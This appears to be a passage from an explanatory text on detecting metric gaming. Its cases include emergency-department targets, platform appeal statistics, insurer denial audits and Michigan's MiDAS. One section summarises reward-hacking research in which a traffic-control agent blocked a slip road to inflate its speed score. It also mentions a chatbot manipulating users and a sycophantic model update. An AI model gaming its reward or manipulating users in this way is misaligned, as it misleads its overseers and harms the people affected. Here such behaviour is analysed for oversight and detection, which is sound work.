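The analyst ignores the two rows next to the target, because the target may have distorted them, and fits a curve to the others. Here the curve is a straight line that falls by 10 calls with each minute, so it predicts 100 calls in the minute before the target and 90 in the minute after. The records show 40 more calls than predicted in the minute before and 40 fewer in the minute after. The simplest explanation is that about 40 calls were moved from the minute after the target to the minute before it.

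A cluster of response times just under the target may reflect altered records or real changes in response times, since a dispatcher might give priority to calls that are about to miss the target. Rounding can also produce a cluster if crews record times in whole minutes, but then similar clusters should appear at five and ten minutes.

A smooth graph doesn't rule out gaming either, because services can improve their reported figures in ways that needn't produce a spike. According to Bevan and Hood, the share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved ambulances from rural to urban depots, which would let them reach more calls within eight minutes but leave rural patients waiting longer.

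### The four-hour target

Since 2004, English emergency departments have had a similar target, which is to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 percent at first and 95 percent from late 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

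Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analysed 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a very large spike just before four hours. They had no systematic records from before the target, so they estimated the missing comparison from the data themselves:

1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval.
2. They chose a window around the target in which it might have changed waiting times. By eye, they set its lower edge at 180 minutes, where the graph changes sharply.
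3. They fitted a flexible curve, a polynomial of degree ten, to the intervals outside the window and continued it through the window.
4. They adjusted the upper edge until the number of patients missing after four hours matched the excess before. This put it at 400 minutes.

The last step works only if the target changes when patients leave and not how many arrive. The method also assumes that hospitals did not treat patients outside the window more slowly to save time for those inside it. Gruber and colleagues tested this assumption in several ways, such as comparing busy and quiet periods, and found no sign of a slowdown.

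The target shortened waits by an estimated 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected. Those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left an estimated 59 minutes earlier.

Hospitals could have produced the spike by entering false times. Accurate waiting times should end in each digit about equally often, but people who make up times may favour certain digits. On this test, less than 1 percent of the records looked wrong. The test would miss a clerk who took exactly ten minutes off a late time, because the last digit stays the same. But 23 percent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which is hard to explain if they could freely rewrite their records.

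The hospitals distorted medical decisions to meet the target. They ordered more tests and admitted more patients, some of whom then received so little treatment that they seem to have been admitted only to end their recorded waiting time. This raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. Yet Gruber and colleagues also estimate that, among the affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent and deaths within a year by 3 percent.

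The estimate of deaths also depends on the assumption that the patients whom doctors hurried through were otherwise similar to those who would have waited as long. Their ages and other recorded characteristics are consistent with this. The researchers attribute the reduction in deaths to the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions, because the reduction and the effect on waits both varied with the severity of patients' conditions, while the reduction did not vary with how crowded the wards were. According to a summary on VoxEU, an economic research site, this part of the evidence is not causal.

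An investigator who took the spike as proof of harm would therefore have been wrong. The same approach could test whether an insurer's deadline does harm. If the share of refusals jumps in the last hours before the deadline, reviewers may be refusing requests just to meet it. Difficult requests may also take longer and be refused more often, but that should raise the share gradually, without a jump at the deadline.

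### Figures that should move together

An organisation that games one figure may overlook another. Analysts therefore look at paired measures, which are two figures whose relationship should change if the organisation games one of them.

If appeals fall while the overturn rate rises, people may be struggling to object. This could be happening if, for example, an insurer issues 1,000 denials every year, but appeals halve from one year to the next and a larger share of them succeed.

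| | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Second year, clearer letters | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Second year, longer form | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Both versions of the second year show the suspicious pattern. With clearer letters, 50 people who would have lost anyway accept their denials, and nobody with a good case gives up. With the longer form, ten people with good cases also give up. Successful appeals then fall from 40 to 30, which helps to tell the two versions apart, but the same drop would occur if the insurer made fewer mistakes.

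In late 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sharply increased its enforcement against nudity and sexual content. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that the number of appeals stayed level, so the appeal rate fell. The number of successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra removals were mistakes, though Meta's reviewers may also have become more lenient. A reader who saw only the appeal rate might have concluded that Meta had become more accurate.

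Another comparison is between complaints made inside an organisation and cases that reach an ombudsman or a court. If internal complaints fall while outside cases rise, people may have given up on the internal process. But the pattern can also have innocent causes, such as an outside body becoming better known or one successful lawsuit encouraging others.

In the EU, social media users can take disputes to independent settlement bodies. Courthouse News reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, and that about half qualified for review. It had nine times as many eligible cases in the last month as in the first. Much of that growth could come from more people learning that the new body exists, and a comparison would also need the platforms' internal complaints for the same months.

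Decisions by outside appeal bodies also need careful reading. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) criticises the large number of default decisions, which the Centre makes in the user's favour when a platform does not send it the disputed content. An overturn rate that includes these decisions partly measures how well platforms cooperate. In Robodebt, cases decided by an outside body would have been an excellent warning if the public had known about them.

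Surveys can also serve as a second measure. In 2004/05, English hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in an independent survey only 77 percent of patients said so. Some patients may have misremembered, or started counting when they joined the queue outside. Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests that waits became somewhat shorter.

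### Facebook's missing appeals

In spring 2020, Instagram's appeal count fell to zero. Its owner, Facebook, had sent content reviewers home in March because of the pandemic and was relying more on software. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible, said the number of appeals was much lower "because we couldn't always offer them" (Rosen 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, covering April to June).

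EFF compared Instagram's figures for alleged terrorist content in that quarter with those in the previous one.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | about 440,000 | more than 380,000 |
| Appeals | about 8,100 | 0 |
| Posts restored after an appeal | 500 | 0 |
| Posts restored without an appeal | 190 | 70 |

Restored posts fell from about 16 to 2 for every 10,000 removals. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about a million posts for child nudity and sexual exploitation and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten. At the first quarter's rate, it would have restored about 8,000.

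Not all of those 8,000 posts were necessarily mistakes. Rosen said the company had concentrated on the most harmful content while it was short of reviewers, so a smaller share of its removals may have been wrong. But nothing suggests that the removals had become almost perfect, even though Instagram's appeal figures would make them look that way.

On its own platform, Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, up from 199,200 the quarter before. Restored posts rose from 3.2 to 6.1 percent of removals. EFF sees the contrast with Instagram as evidence that appeals are important, but the comparison doesn't support that very well, because no appeals prompted the 533,000 restorations on Facebook. A company can find some of its own mistakes, for instance when it discovers a fault in its software.

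Users could still tell the company they disagreed with a removal, and Rosen said staff reviewed many of these cases and restored content where appropriate. If Facebook did not count those messages as appeals, it may have restored some posts in the "without appeal" column because users objected.

There is no sign that Facebook restricted appeals to improve its figures. It disclosed the restriction and gave a plausible reason for it, and the data summary in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) includes a note about it. Without that note, a reader would have had to notice that appeals disappeared in many categories at once, which better decisions would be unlikely to cause.

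### The first mandatory figures from US insurers

Since 2026, many US health insurers have had to publish their prior authorization figures every year. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and plans sold on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. In August, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analysed the first figures, for 2025, from 14 of the largest companies.

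| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Standard denials overturned, as a share of those appealed | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median response, standard requests | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median response, urgent requests | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

The higher overturn rate in Medicare Advantage doesn't necessarily mean that insurers' first decisions are worse there. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this may lead insurers to look more carefully at appeals. The other two markets have no automatic outside review, so their lower overturn rates may partly reflect stricter decisions on appeal.

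The median of about a day is well below the legal limit, which was 14 or 15 days for standard requests in 2025. But the median can stay low while many people wait for weeks, as in the earlier example of software that approves most requests immediately. Insurers publish only the mean and the median, so outsiders cannot check for bunching at the deadline. Reporting the share of decisions made within seven days is optional.

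The biggest gap is that insurers have to publish percentages but not the counts behind them. They report the share of appeals that succeeded but don't have to say how many people appealed, so a reader can't calculate the appeal rate or check whether it fell while the overturn rate rose.

Missing counts also distort averages. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One grants 90 of 100 appeals, and the other grants 360 of 900. Their overturn rates are 90 and 40 percent, which average to 65 percent, but only 45 percent of all appeals succeeded. KFF weighted insurers by membership, so its overturn rates could be distorted in this way.

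An overturn rate of 0 percent is particularly hard to interpret. It can mean that nobody appealed, that the insurer rejected every appeal, or that it classed most of them as invalid. Automattic, the company that runs Tumblr and WordPress.com, publishes the results of appeals against its handling of users' reports. In its *Report Appeals*, the share approved is 0 percent, but the counts show that the company rejected only 2 of the 161 appeals and classed the other 159 as invalid. Many of these may have been spam or sent to the wrong place. It is still important to know why they were invalid, and readers who saw only the percentage would not know to ask.

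Reported percentages can also conflict. In April, KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) noted that UnitedHealthcare reported approving 95 percent of Medicare Advantage requests. In KFF's August analysis, UnitedHealthcare's parent company denied 17 percent of standard Medicare Advantage requests. The figures may cover different requests or treat decisions reversed on appeal differently, but KFF doesn't explain the discrepancy.

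### An insurer that published its counts

Memorial Hermann Health Plan, a Texas insurer, reported that it received 16,986 standard requests in 2025 and denied 667 of them, or 3.9 percent. It also reported 1,415 appeals, of which it granted 1,360, or 96 percent.

The insurer therefore had more than twice as many appeals as denials, and it does not explain why. Some appeals may concern denials from the previous year or requests it only partly approved. The insurer may also have counted only denials that still stood after appeal. In that case, it would originally have denied 667 + 1,360 = 2,027 requests, or 11.9 percent, three times the published rate.

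The report also gives response times such as 27.00 and 6.00 without specifying hours or days. It lists 9,044 standard requests, only 53 percent of the total, as decided within seven days.

None of this suggests dishonesty, since an insurer that wanted to mislead would be unlikely to publish counts that contradict each other. Most of the larger companies avoided such questions by publishing less. If Memorial Hermann had published only percentages, its report would have shown a low denial rate and a generous appeals process, and nobody could have seen that the two were inconsistent.

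CMS addressed some of these problems in July 2026 with an updated template, *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*. Insurers must state the units of their response times and may no longer round a median of a few hours to "0 days". They must also publish the figures on pages that visitors can reach by ordinary navigation. An earlier edition "recommended" denominators for the percentages, and the new one calls them "expected". Counts are still voluntary, though CMS highly recommends them.

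The template measures response time from when the insurer receives a request, not from when the doctor sends it. It doesn't define when a request with missing documents counts as received, so an insurer might still restart the clock by calling a request incomplete.

A rule that CMS (2026) proposed in April would make the counts mandatory. Insurers would also have to publish how many requests they still denied after an appeal and how many they denied after extending the time for review. Similar figures for prescription drugs would follow. Readers could use such counts to calculate the appeal rate. For example, the invented numbers in the July template include 10,000 denials, 5,000 appeals and 3,000 reversals, so the appeal rate is 50 percent.

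The proposal does not require figures for each type of treatment, according to KFF. So an insurer could approve nearly all scans and refuse most rehabilitation without changing its overall rate. Massachusetts collected figures by type of service in 2025 and then banned prior authorization for several services that insurers nearly always approved.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on platforms, requires online platforms to publish something closer to an error rate: an indicator of how accurate their automated moderation is, along with the method behind it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the DSA doesn't define accuracy.

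A platform's reported accuracy depends greatly on whether it is measured over all posts or only over removals. Suppose a platform checks 100 million posts and removes a million, of which 50,000 were harmless. If it missed no harmful posts, it made the right decision on 99.95 percent of all posts, but 5 percent of its removals were wrong. The error rate among removals is the figure that matters to people whose posts are removed.

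A platform can also compute its error rate from successful appeals, which leaves out every error that was never corrected. If one in ten of the 50,000 people affected appeals and wins, the platform counts 5,000 errors and reports an error rate of 0.5 percent. Making appeals harder would lower this figure further, and Instagram's error rate for spring 2020 would have been 0 percent by this method.

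It is often hard to tell which platforms game their figures. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) finds that many do not clearly explain how they compile their statistics. Common reporting templates became mandatory in July 2025, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with consistency and completeness in the first reports that all eight of the largest social media platforms in the EU published in the new format.

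Some of these problems can be seen only by comparing the reported figures with a second source. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after adding every business and the average number of foreign tourists, Trujillo and colleagues could account for fewer than 29 million. Google, YouTube's owner, attributes possible overcounting to privacy protections that make it hard to follow one person across several devices, although the figure refers to signed-in users. In earlier reports, X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation, but they did not mark the individual decisions they submitted to a public EU database as fully automated.

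Successful appeals are more useful as a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that each one is a removal that the platform itself has admitted was wrong, so the true number of wrong removals must be at least as high. Let D be the number of removals and R the number later reversed. If a share ε of the reversals did not correct real mistakes, for instance because a reviewer restored a post as a favour, the error rate is at least

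(1 − ε) × R / D.

Suppose a platform promises that at most 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If all the reversals were justified, the error rate is at least 4.7 percent and the platform has broken its promise. Even if some were unjustified, it has still broken its promise unless they make up more than 36 percent of the reversals.

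This works even if the people who appeal are not typical. If few people appeal, the minimum is low but still valid. A high minimum can therefore show that a system is bad, but a low one doesn't show that it is good.

However, the minimum is valid only under strict conditions. The reversals must belong to the removals in D, so the minimum would be meaningless for a report like Memorial Hermann's, where appeals outnumber denials. The second reviewer must also have judged the same evidence by the same standard, which rules out many reversals in health insurance, where appeals often include new documents. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on data from Meta or anyone else.

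The DSA also makes the check difficult to use. It does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so there may be none to compare the minimum with. If a platform calculates its error rate from successful appeals, the comparison is circular. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally over the DSA's first two years. To turn those nearly 50 million reversals into a minimum error rate, an analyst would also need the total number of decisions platforms made, including those users did not contest.

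### Comparing a trained system with a trusted one

An investigator may be able to examine a trained system's behaviour directly. One method, a form of anomaly detection, is to compare the system with one whose behaviour people already trust and look for unusual differences.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed this as a test for reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one of their simulations, software controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward the software for a high average speed. Less capable versions let cars merge, while more capable versions learned to block the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving quickly while the other cars waited. The average speed looked excellent despite the delays, as did the official waiting times in Phoenix.

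The researchers then tested detectors that measured how differently a trusted policy and an unknown one acted in the same situations. The best detector varied from task to task, so the study did not produce a dependable one. A dependable detector still seems necessary, because the software's behaviour could change abruptly as it became more capable, which makes the record of earlier versions a poor guide to the next one.

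An insurer could give the same 1,000 files to its new software and to experienced staff. If the staff refuse 100 requests and the software refuses 110, the small difference could come entirely from 20 patients who rarely appeal, of whom the staff would refuse 2 and the software 12. An investigator would notice this only by comparing groups separately, and would have to know which groups to compare. The chatbot that manipulated only 2 percent of its simulated users would pose the same difficulty.

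A difference from the baseline does not prove gaming. If software corrects the staff's mistakes, its decisions will also differ from theirs, and measuring only the size of the difference doesn't show whether the decisions got better or worse. The baseline may also be faulty. If the staff already refuse too many people who seldom appeal, software that copies them will pass the test.

The comparison also has to use a measure other than the score the system learned to raise, which OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic update did not do. For the insurer, the most informative files are the ones where the software and the staff disagree. Someone who knows neither decision would have to read those files and work out the right answer.

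## Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Successful appeals set a minimum for an insurer's error rate, as they do for a platform's, but the true rate can be far higher. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, and patients appeal 1,000 of the denials and win 800. If every ruling on appeal is correct, 800 of the contested denials were wrong and 200 were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,000, so the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 8 percent, if all of those were right, to 98 percent, if all were wrong.

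If a is the share of denials that people appeal and v is the share of those appeals that succeed, the error rate lies between

av and av + 1 − a.

The distance between these limits is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. An insurer that suppresses appeals also reduces the evidence about its errors. If only 1 percent of patients appeal and they win as often as before, the range widens to 0.8–99.8 percent.

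Published figures for US insurers give similarly wide ranges. The table's figures for all Medicare Advantage denials come from KFF. Those for nursing care after a hospital stay come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS). Those for Affordable Care Act plans come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

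| | Denials appealed | Appeals successful | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing requests in Medicare Advantage, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Claims in Affordable Care Act plans, 2024 | under 1% | 34% | under 0.4% | over 99% |

One way to narrow the range is to assume that people who don't appeal have weaker cases than people who do. In the first example, this lowers the upper limit from 98 to 80 percent, because the error rate among uncontested denials then can't exceed the overturn rate. The assumption is plausible for well-informed patients, but it fails if the worst denials go to people who never received the letter.

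Rulings on appeal can also be wrong, in either direction. Some overturn denials that were reasonable given the original documents, as AHIP, the trade association of US health insurers, stresses in Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. But ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* reports that outside reviewers in New York overturned 46.7 percent of 51,394 cases at the third level of appeal. People who persist that long probably have better cases than most, so this figure doesn't show how often insurers get appeals wrong overall.

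These mistakes matter less than the decisions nobody appealed. If a quarter of the 800 successful appeals succeeded only because of new documents, and half of the 200 failed ones should have succeeded, known errors fall from 800 to 700, and the range of possible error rates moves from 8–98 percent to 7–97 percent.

### Drawing a random sample

To narrow the range much further, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. An auditor can number the 9,000 uncontested denials, let a computer pick 400 at random and have independent reviewers decide each one again. If the reviewers find that a share p of the sample was wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is about

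1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/400).

The margin of error is largest when p is one half, at 4.9 percentage points. If the reviewers find 60 wrong denials, or 15 percent of the sample, the margin is 3.5 points. Adding the errors already found on appeal gives an overall error rate of 8 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5 percent. The range of possible overall error rates shrinks from 8–98 percent to roughly 18–25 percent.

The total number of denials hardly affects the margin of error, so a sample of 400 files would work about as well for the 3.6 million uncontested Medicare Advantage denials of 2024. But the files have to be chosen at random. Files that the insurer's staff pick or that unhappy doctors send in aren't a representative sample, and neither are appeals.

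A simple random sample can contain too few files from a small group to reveal that the insurer treats it badly. In June 2024, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. If nursing home residents received 300 of the 9,000 uncontested denials, a sample of 400 would contain only about 13 of their files. An auditor can instead stratify the sample by drawing a fixed number of files from each group, such as 200 from residents and 200 from other patients.

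The auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If 60 percent of the residents' denials and 5 percent of the others were wrong, the overall error rate would be 6.8 percent, because residents account for only one denial in 30. An unweighted average would give 32.5 percent.

Reviewers who know that the insurer refused a request may defer to that decision, or they may look for faults because they distrust insurers. To hide which requests were refused, the auditor can mix in approved ones and remove the decision and the insurer's reasons from every file, including any persuasive letter that the insurer's software wrote.

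Seeing approved requests also helps reviewers judge how strong a request is. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reports that federal courts review only about 3 percent of the disability benefit decisions made by the Social Security Administration's own judges. Claimants choose all of these cases, because the government cannot appeal. A federal judge who rarely sees the claims that the agency grants may therefore mistake a fairly weak claim for an above-average one.

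Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate when the true rate is low. If 5 percent of denials are wrong and reviewers misjudge one file in ten, they will report an error rate of 14 percent. Of those 14 points, 4.5 are real errors and 9.5 are correct denials that the reviewers misjudged.

An auditor can measure how often reviewers make mistakes by slipping in files with a known answer. Suppose reviewers mark a tenth of the correct decisions as wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones as correct. If they then mark 14 percent of all decisions as wrong, the auditor can work out that the true rate is 5 percent. This is a better check than having two people review each file independently and counting how often they disagree, because two reviewers who each marked a tenth of the files as wrong at random would still agree on 82 percent of them.

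### One week of Medicare Advantage denials

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) comes close to this design. It covers denials issued between 1 and 7 June 2019 by 15 of the largest insurers, which had nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The office randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. After it removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained.

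The office stratified the sample by type of denial and size of insurer. It took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials, to reduce the burden on them. The 50 prior authorization files from the two largest insurers represented 5,177 denials, or about 104 per file, while the 120 files from the nine smallest represented 2,514, or about 21 per file.

Experts in coverage and billing rules checked the files first. If a case raised a medical question, a doctor read the records. The office accepted the denial if the doctor considered the treatment unnecessary. If the doctor considered it necessary or wanted a second opinion, three doctors discussed the case. The office counted the denial as a possible error only if they agreed that the treatment was necessary. An expert then checked the remaining coverage rules.

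This procedure probably missed more errors than it wrongly reported, because a doctor could side with the insurer without anyone else agreeing. However, the reviewers knew that every case was a denial, and the files included the insurer's reasons.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization denials that met Medicare's coverage rules | 13.3% | 8.9–19.3% |
| Prior authorization denials that met the rules and that the insurer reversed within three months | 2.8% | 1.4–5.7% |
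| Payment denials that met coverage and billing rules | 18.1% | 11.7–26.8% |

Traditional Medicare would probably have approved the denied requests in the first row. Insurers reversed only about a fifth of these denials within three months, which left roughly ten uncorrected errors per 100 denials. In the sample, everyone who appealed such a denial won, but most of these denials were never appealed.

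The appeal figures for 2019 were consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 6 percent to more than 98 percent. The audit narrowed this range to between 9 and 19 percent for the week it covered.

It also found causes that could not be seen from appeal rates. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that is not in Medicare's rules. Another asked for records of earlier treatment that were already in the patient's file, then denied the request for lack of information. In a third case, an insurer refused a $108 payment for physical therapy because of a programming fault. The insurer discovered the fault only when the office asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

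Although 13.3 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, the insurers did not necessarily break those rules each time. CMS allows insurers to add their own clinical criteria if these are no more restrictive than Medicare's. When an insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first, the HHS Office of Inspector General could not tell whether CMS would permit the denial, because CMS's guidance was too vague.

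Insurers criticised the size of the sample. AHIP's *Federal Government's Report on Medicare Advantage* (2022) calls it "extraordinarily small" and points out that only 33 of the 247 prior authorization denials raised concerns, and that insurers reversed seven of those within three months. It adds that many of these cases mainly showed a need for clearer government guidance. HFMA's *OIG calls out issues with denials of payment and services* (2022) quotes the Better Medicare Alliance, a Medicare Advantage advocacy group, which stressed that nearly nine in ten of the denials were consistent with Medicare's rules.

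AHIP is right about the guidance, but its objection to the small sample is weaker. The confidence interval allows for the sample size, and its lower end is still almost 9 percent. If every week had been like the one sampled, the 15 insurers would have denied about 57,000 to 123,000 requests a year that met the rules. The use of a single week is a bigger weakness, because the interval cannot show whether that week was typical. The data also predate much of the insurers' automation.

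### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

Michigan re-examined its uncontested decisions only after a scandal. The state's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reports that state law provided for penalties of 400 percent.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The total in the last row is calculated from the first two rows.

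| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7 percent of the total. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Open Minds also reports that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Even so, appeals would have proved only about 7 percent of all cases wrong, because so few people appealed.

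Some accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93 percent instead of 85. The 93 percent figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The later 85 percent figure covers nearly twice as many computer-only cases.

In most of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published while the review was under way, reports that 5 percent of reversals involved no overpayment. The Unemployment Insurance Agency owed a refund in 13 percent of the reversed cases, partly because it had often not collected the penalty. So MiDAS was much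 worse at identifying fraud than at identifying overpayments.

The agency also reviewed its own decisions, under new leaders and after pressure from Congress, so an independent reviewer might have reached a somewhat different figure. But discovering the problem earlier would have taken little work. If 85 percent of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of ten would have had a 99.9 percent chance of containing at least five wrong ones.

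### Test complaints and easier appeals

An audit of files misses objections that never reach a file. At the Phoenix hospital, for instance, some veterans' requests existed only as printouts that nobody had collected. A regulator can check for lost objections by submitting test complaints whose correct outcomes it already knows.

A regulator could write 200 test complaints, half of which should succeed under the organisation's own rules, and submit them through the public's usual channels. If the organisation records 120 of them and grants 45 of the 100 valid ones, the regulator learns that 40 percent of the complaints were never recorded and that fewer than half of the valid ones succeeded. The regulator can also send the same complaint in fluent and in broken English to see which version gets further. This is especially easy with a chatbot, which can receive thousands of differently worded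 complaints in a day.

Test complaints are harder to use with an insurer, because each complaint needs a real member and medical records. A regulator could arrange for fictitious members to be added to the insurer's database, but software might treat people with no medical history differently. The tests also take up staff time, and they measure how an organisation handles objections, not how many of its real decisions are wrong.

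Another check is to vary at random how hard it is to appeal. The AppealMod experiment did this by adding a form for some users, but an organisation can also make appeals easier for some people and leave the process unchanged for the rest. The table shows how an insurer might test a letter that includes a completed appeal form, which the patient only has to sign.

| | Usual letter | Letter with completed form |
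|---|---|---|
| Denials | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals | 500 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 400 | 650 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 65% |

The letters are assigned at random, so the error rate should be about the same in both groups. If the rulings are correct, the second group shows that at least 13 percent of denials are wrong, while the first shows only that at least 8 percent are. Half of the extra 500 appeals succeeded, so the usual letter was keeping many people with good cases from appealing. The overturn rate fell even though the insurer corrected more mistakes.

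Appeal reviewers must not know which letter a patient received, or they might treat the two groups differently. Even with the easier letter, patients don't appeal 80 percent of denials. In an audit, the insurer would instead review every denial in a random group without waiting for an appeal.

### Automatic outside review

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. The patient does not have to appeal again, which makes it harder for an insurer to protect bad denials by rejecting appeals.

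Medicaid managed care, in which states pay private insurers, has no such rule. KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* reports that most states do not offer outside medical review, and that federal law does not require states to monitor insurers' denials. According to Healthcare Dive, only 5 percent of the denials that Medicaid insurers upheld went to an outside reviewer. In its 2023 report on these insurers, the HHS Office of Inspector General cites limited outside review as one reason for concern that some patients may not be getting the care they need. Its recommendations include automatic outside review and regular state checks of a sample of denials.

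Only the second of these recommendations would reach people who never appeal. In the example at the start, insurers upheld 200 of 10,000 denials on appeal, so a rule that automatically sent upheld denials to an outside reviewer would cover 2 percent of all denials. That review would test whether appeal rulings are correct, but it would not check the 9,000 denials that nobody appealed.

### Costs and blind spots

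Audits take time and money. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on each of 400 files, the work takes 400 hours, or $60,000 at $150 an hour. The HHS Office of Inspector General reduced the cost by asking doctors to examine only the 162 of 430 files that raised medical questions, but it still published its results almost three years after the denials.

For a large insurer, $60,000 a year is a small expense. A local benefits office that refuses 500 people a year could check 100 files and accept a margin of error of about nine percentage points, or combine the results of several years.

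Adding reviewers does not help if they all miss the same errors as the system. If the Inspector General's reviewers had used the insurers' criteria, they would probably have accepted the decision to deny a CT scan to someone who had not had an X-ray. Reviewers who see only the file also miss what the claimant could have told them. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency notes that people often present facts at appeal hearings that are new to the agency.

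An AI auditor could also share the errors of the system it checks. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong and that 60 of those come from one misreading of a rule. A reviewer who catches nine in ten errors will find about 90. A language model that learned the same misreading from the same past decisions might miss all 60 and catch nine in ten of the other 40, finding only 36. A second copy of the model would agree with the first. To guard against this, auditors can contact the patient or doctor in some cases and include test files with mistakes that the system is not known to make.

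Audits can also be gamed. An insurer that knows in advance which files an auditor will read can handle those more carefully. An insurer that supplies the list of denials can leave some out, for example by logging them as incomplete requests. The Inspector General asked for the files three months after the denials, too late for insurers to make the original decisions more carefully. The request prompted insurers to reverse a few of the denials, but the office did not count these among the reversals within three months. However, it relied on the insurers for the list of denials. Drawing the sample from the original requests would make omissions easier to detect.

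CMS already reviews samples of denials in its yearly audits of Medicare Advantage insurers, but the HHS Office of Inspector General points out that CMS does not calculate what share of them were wrong. CMS instead reported that the average number of issues per audit fell by about 70 percent between 2012 and 2019, which AHIP cited as evidence of better performance. Insurers may have improved, but they may also have learned what the auditors look for.

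The results of outside review also count towards the Star Ratings, CMS's quality grades for insurers, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage beneficiaries are filing appeals*. An insurer can protect its rating by granting appeals it might lose before they reach the outside reviewer. This helps the patients who appealed, but the insurer can keep making the same mistakes with patients who don't. It would have more reason to stop if the rating also depended on a random sample of uncontested denials, chosen after the decisions and judged by reviewers the insurer does not pay.
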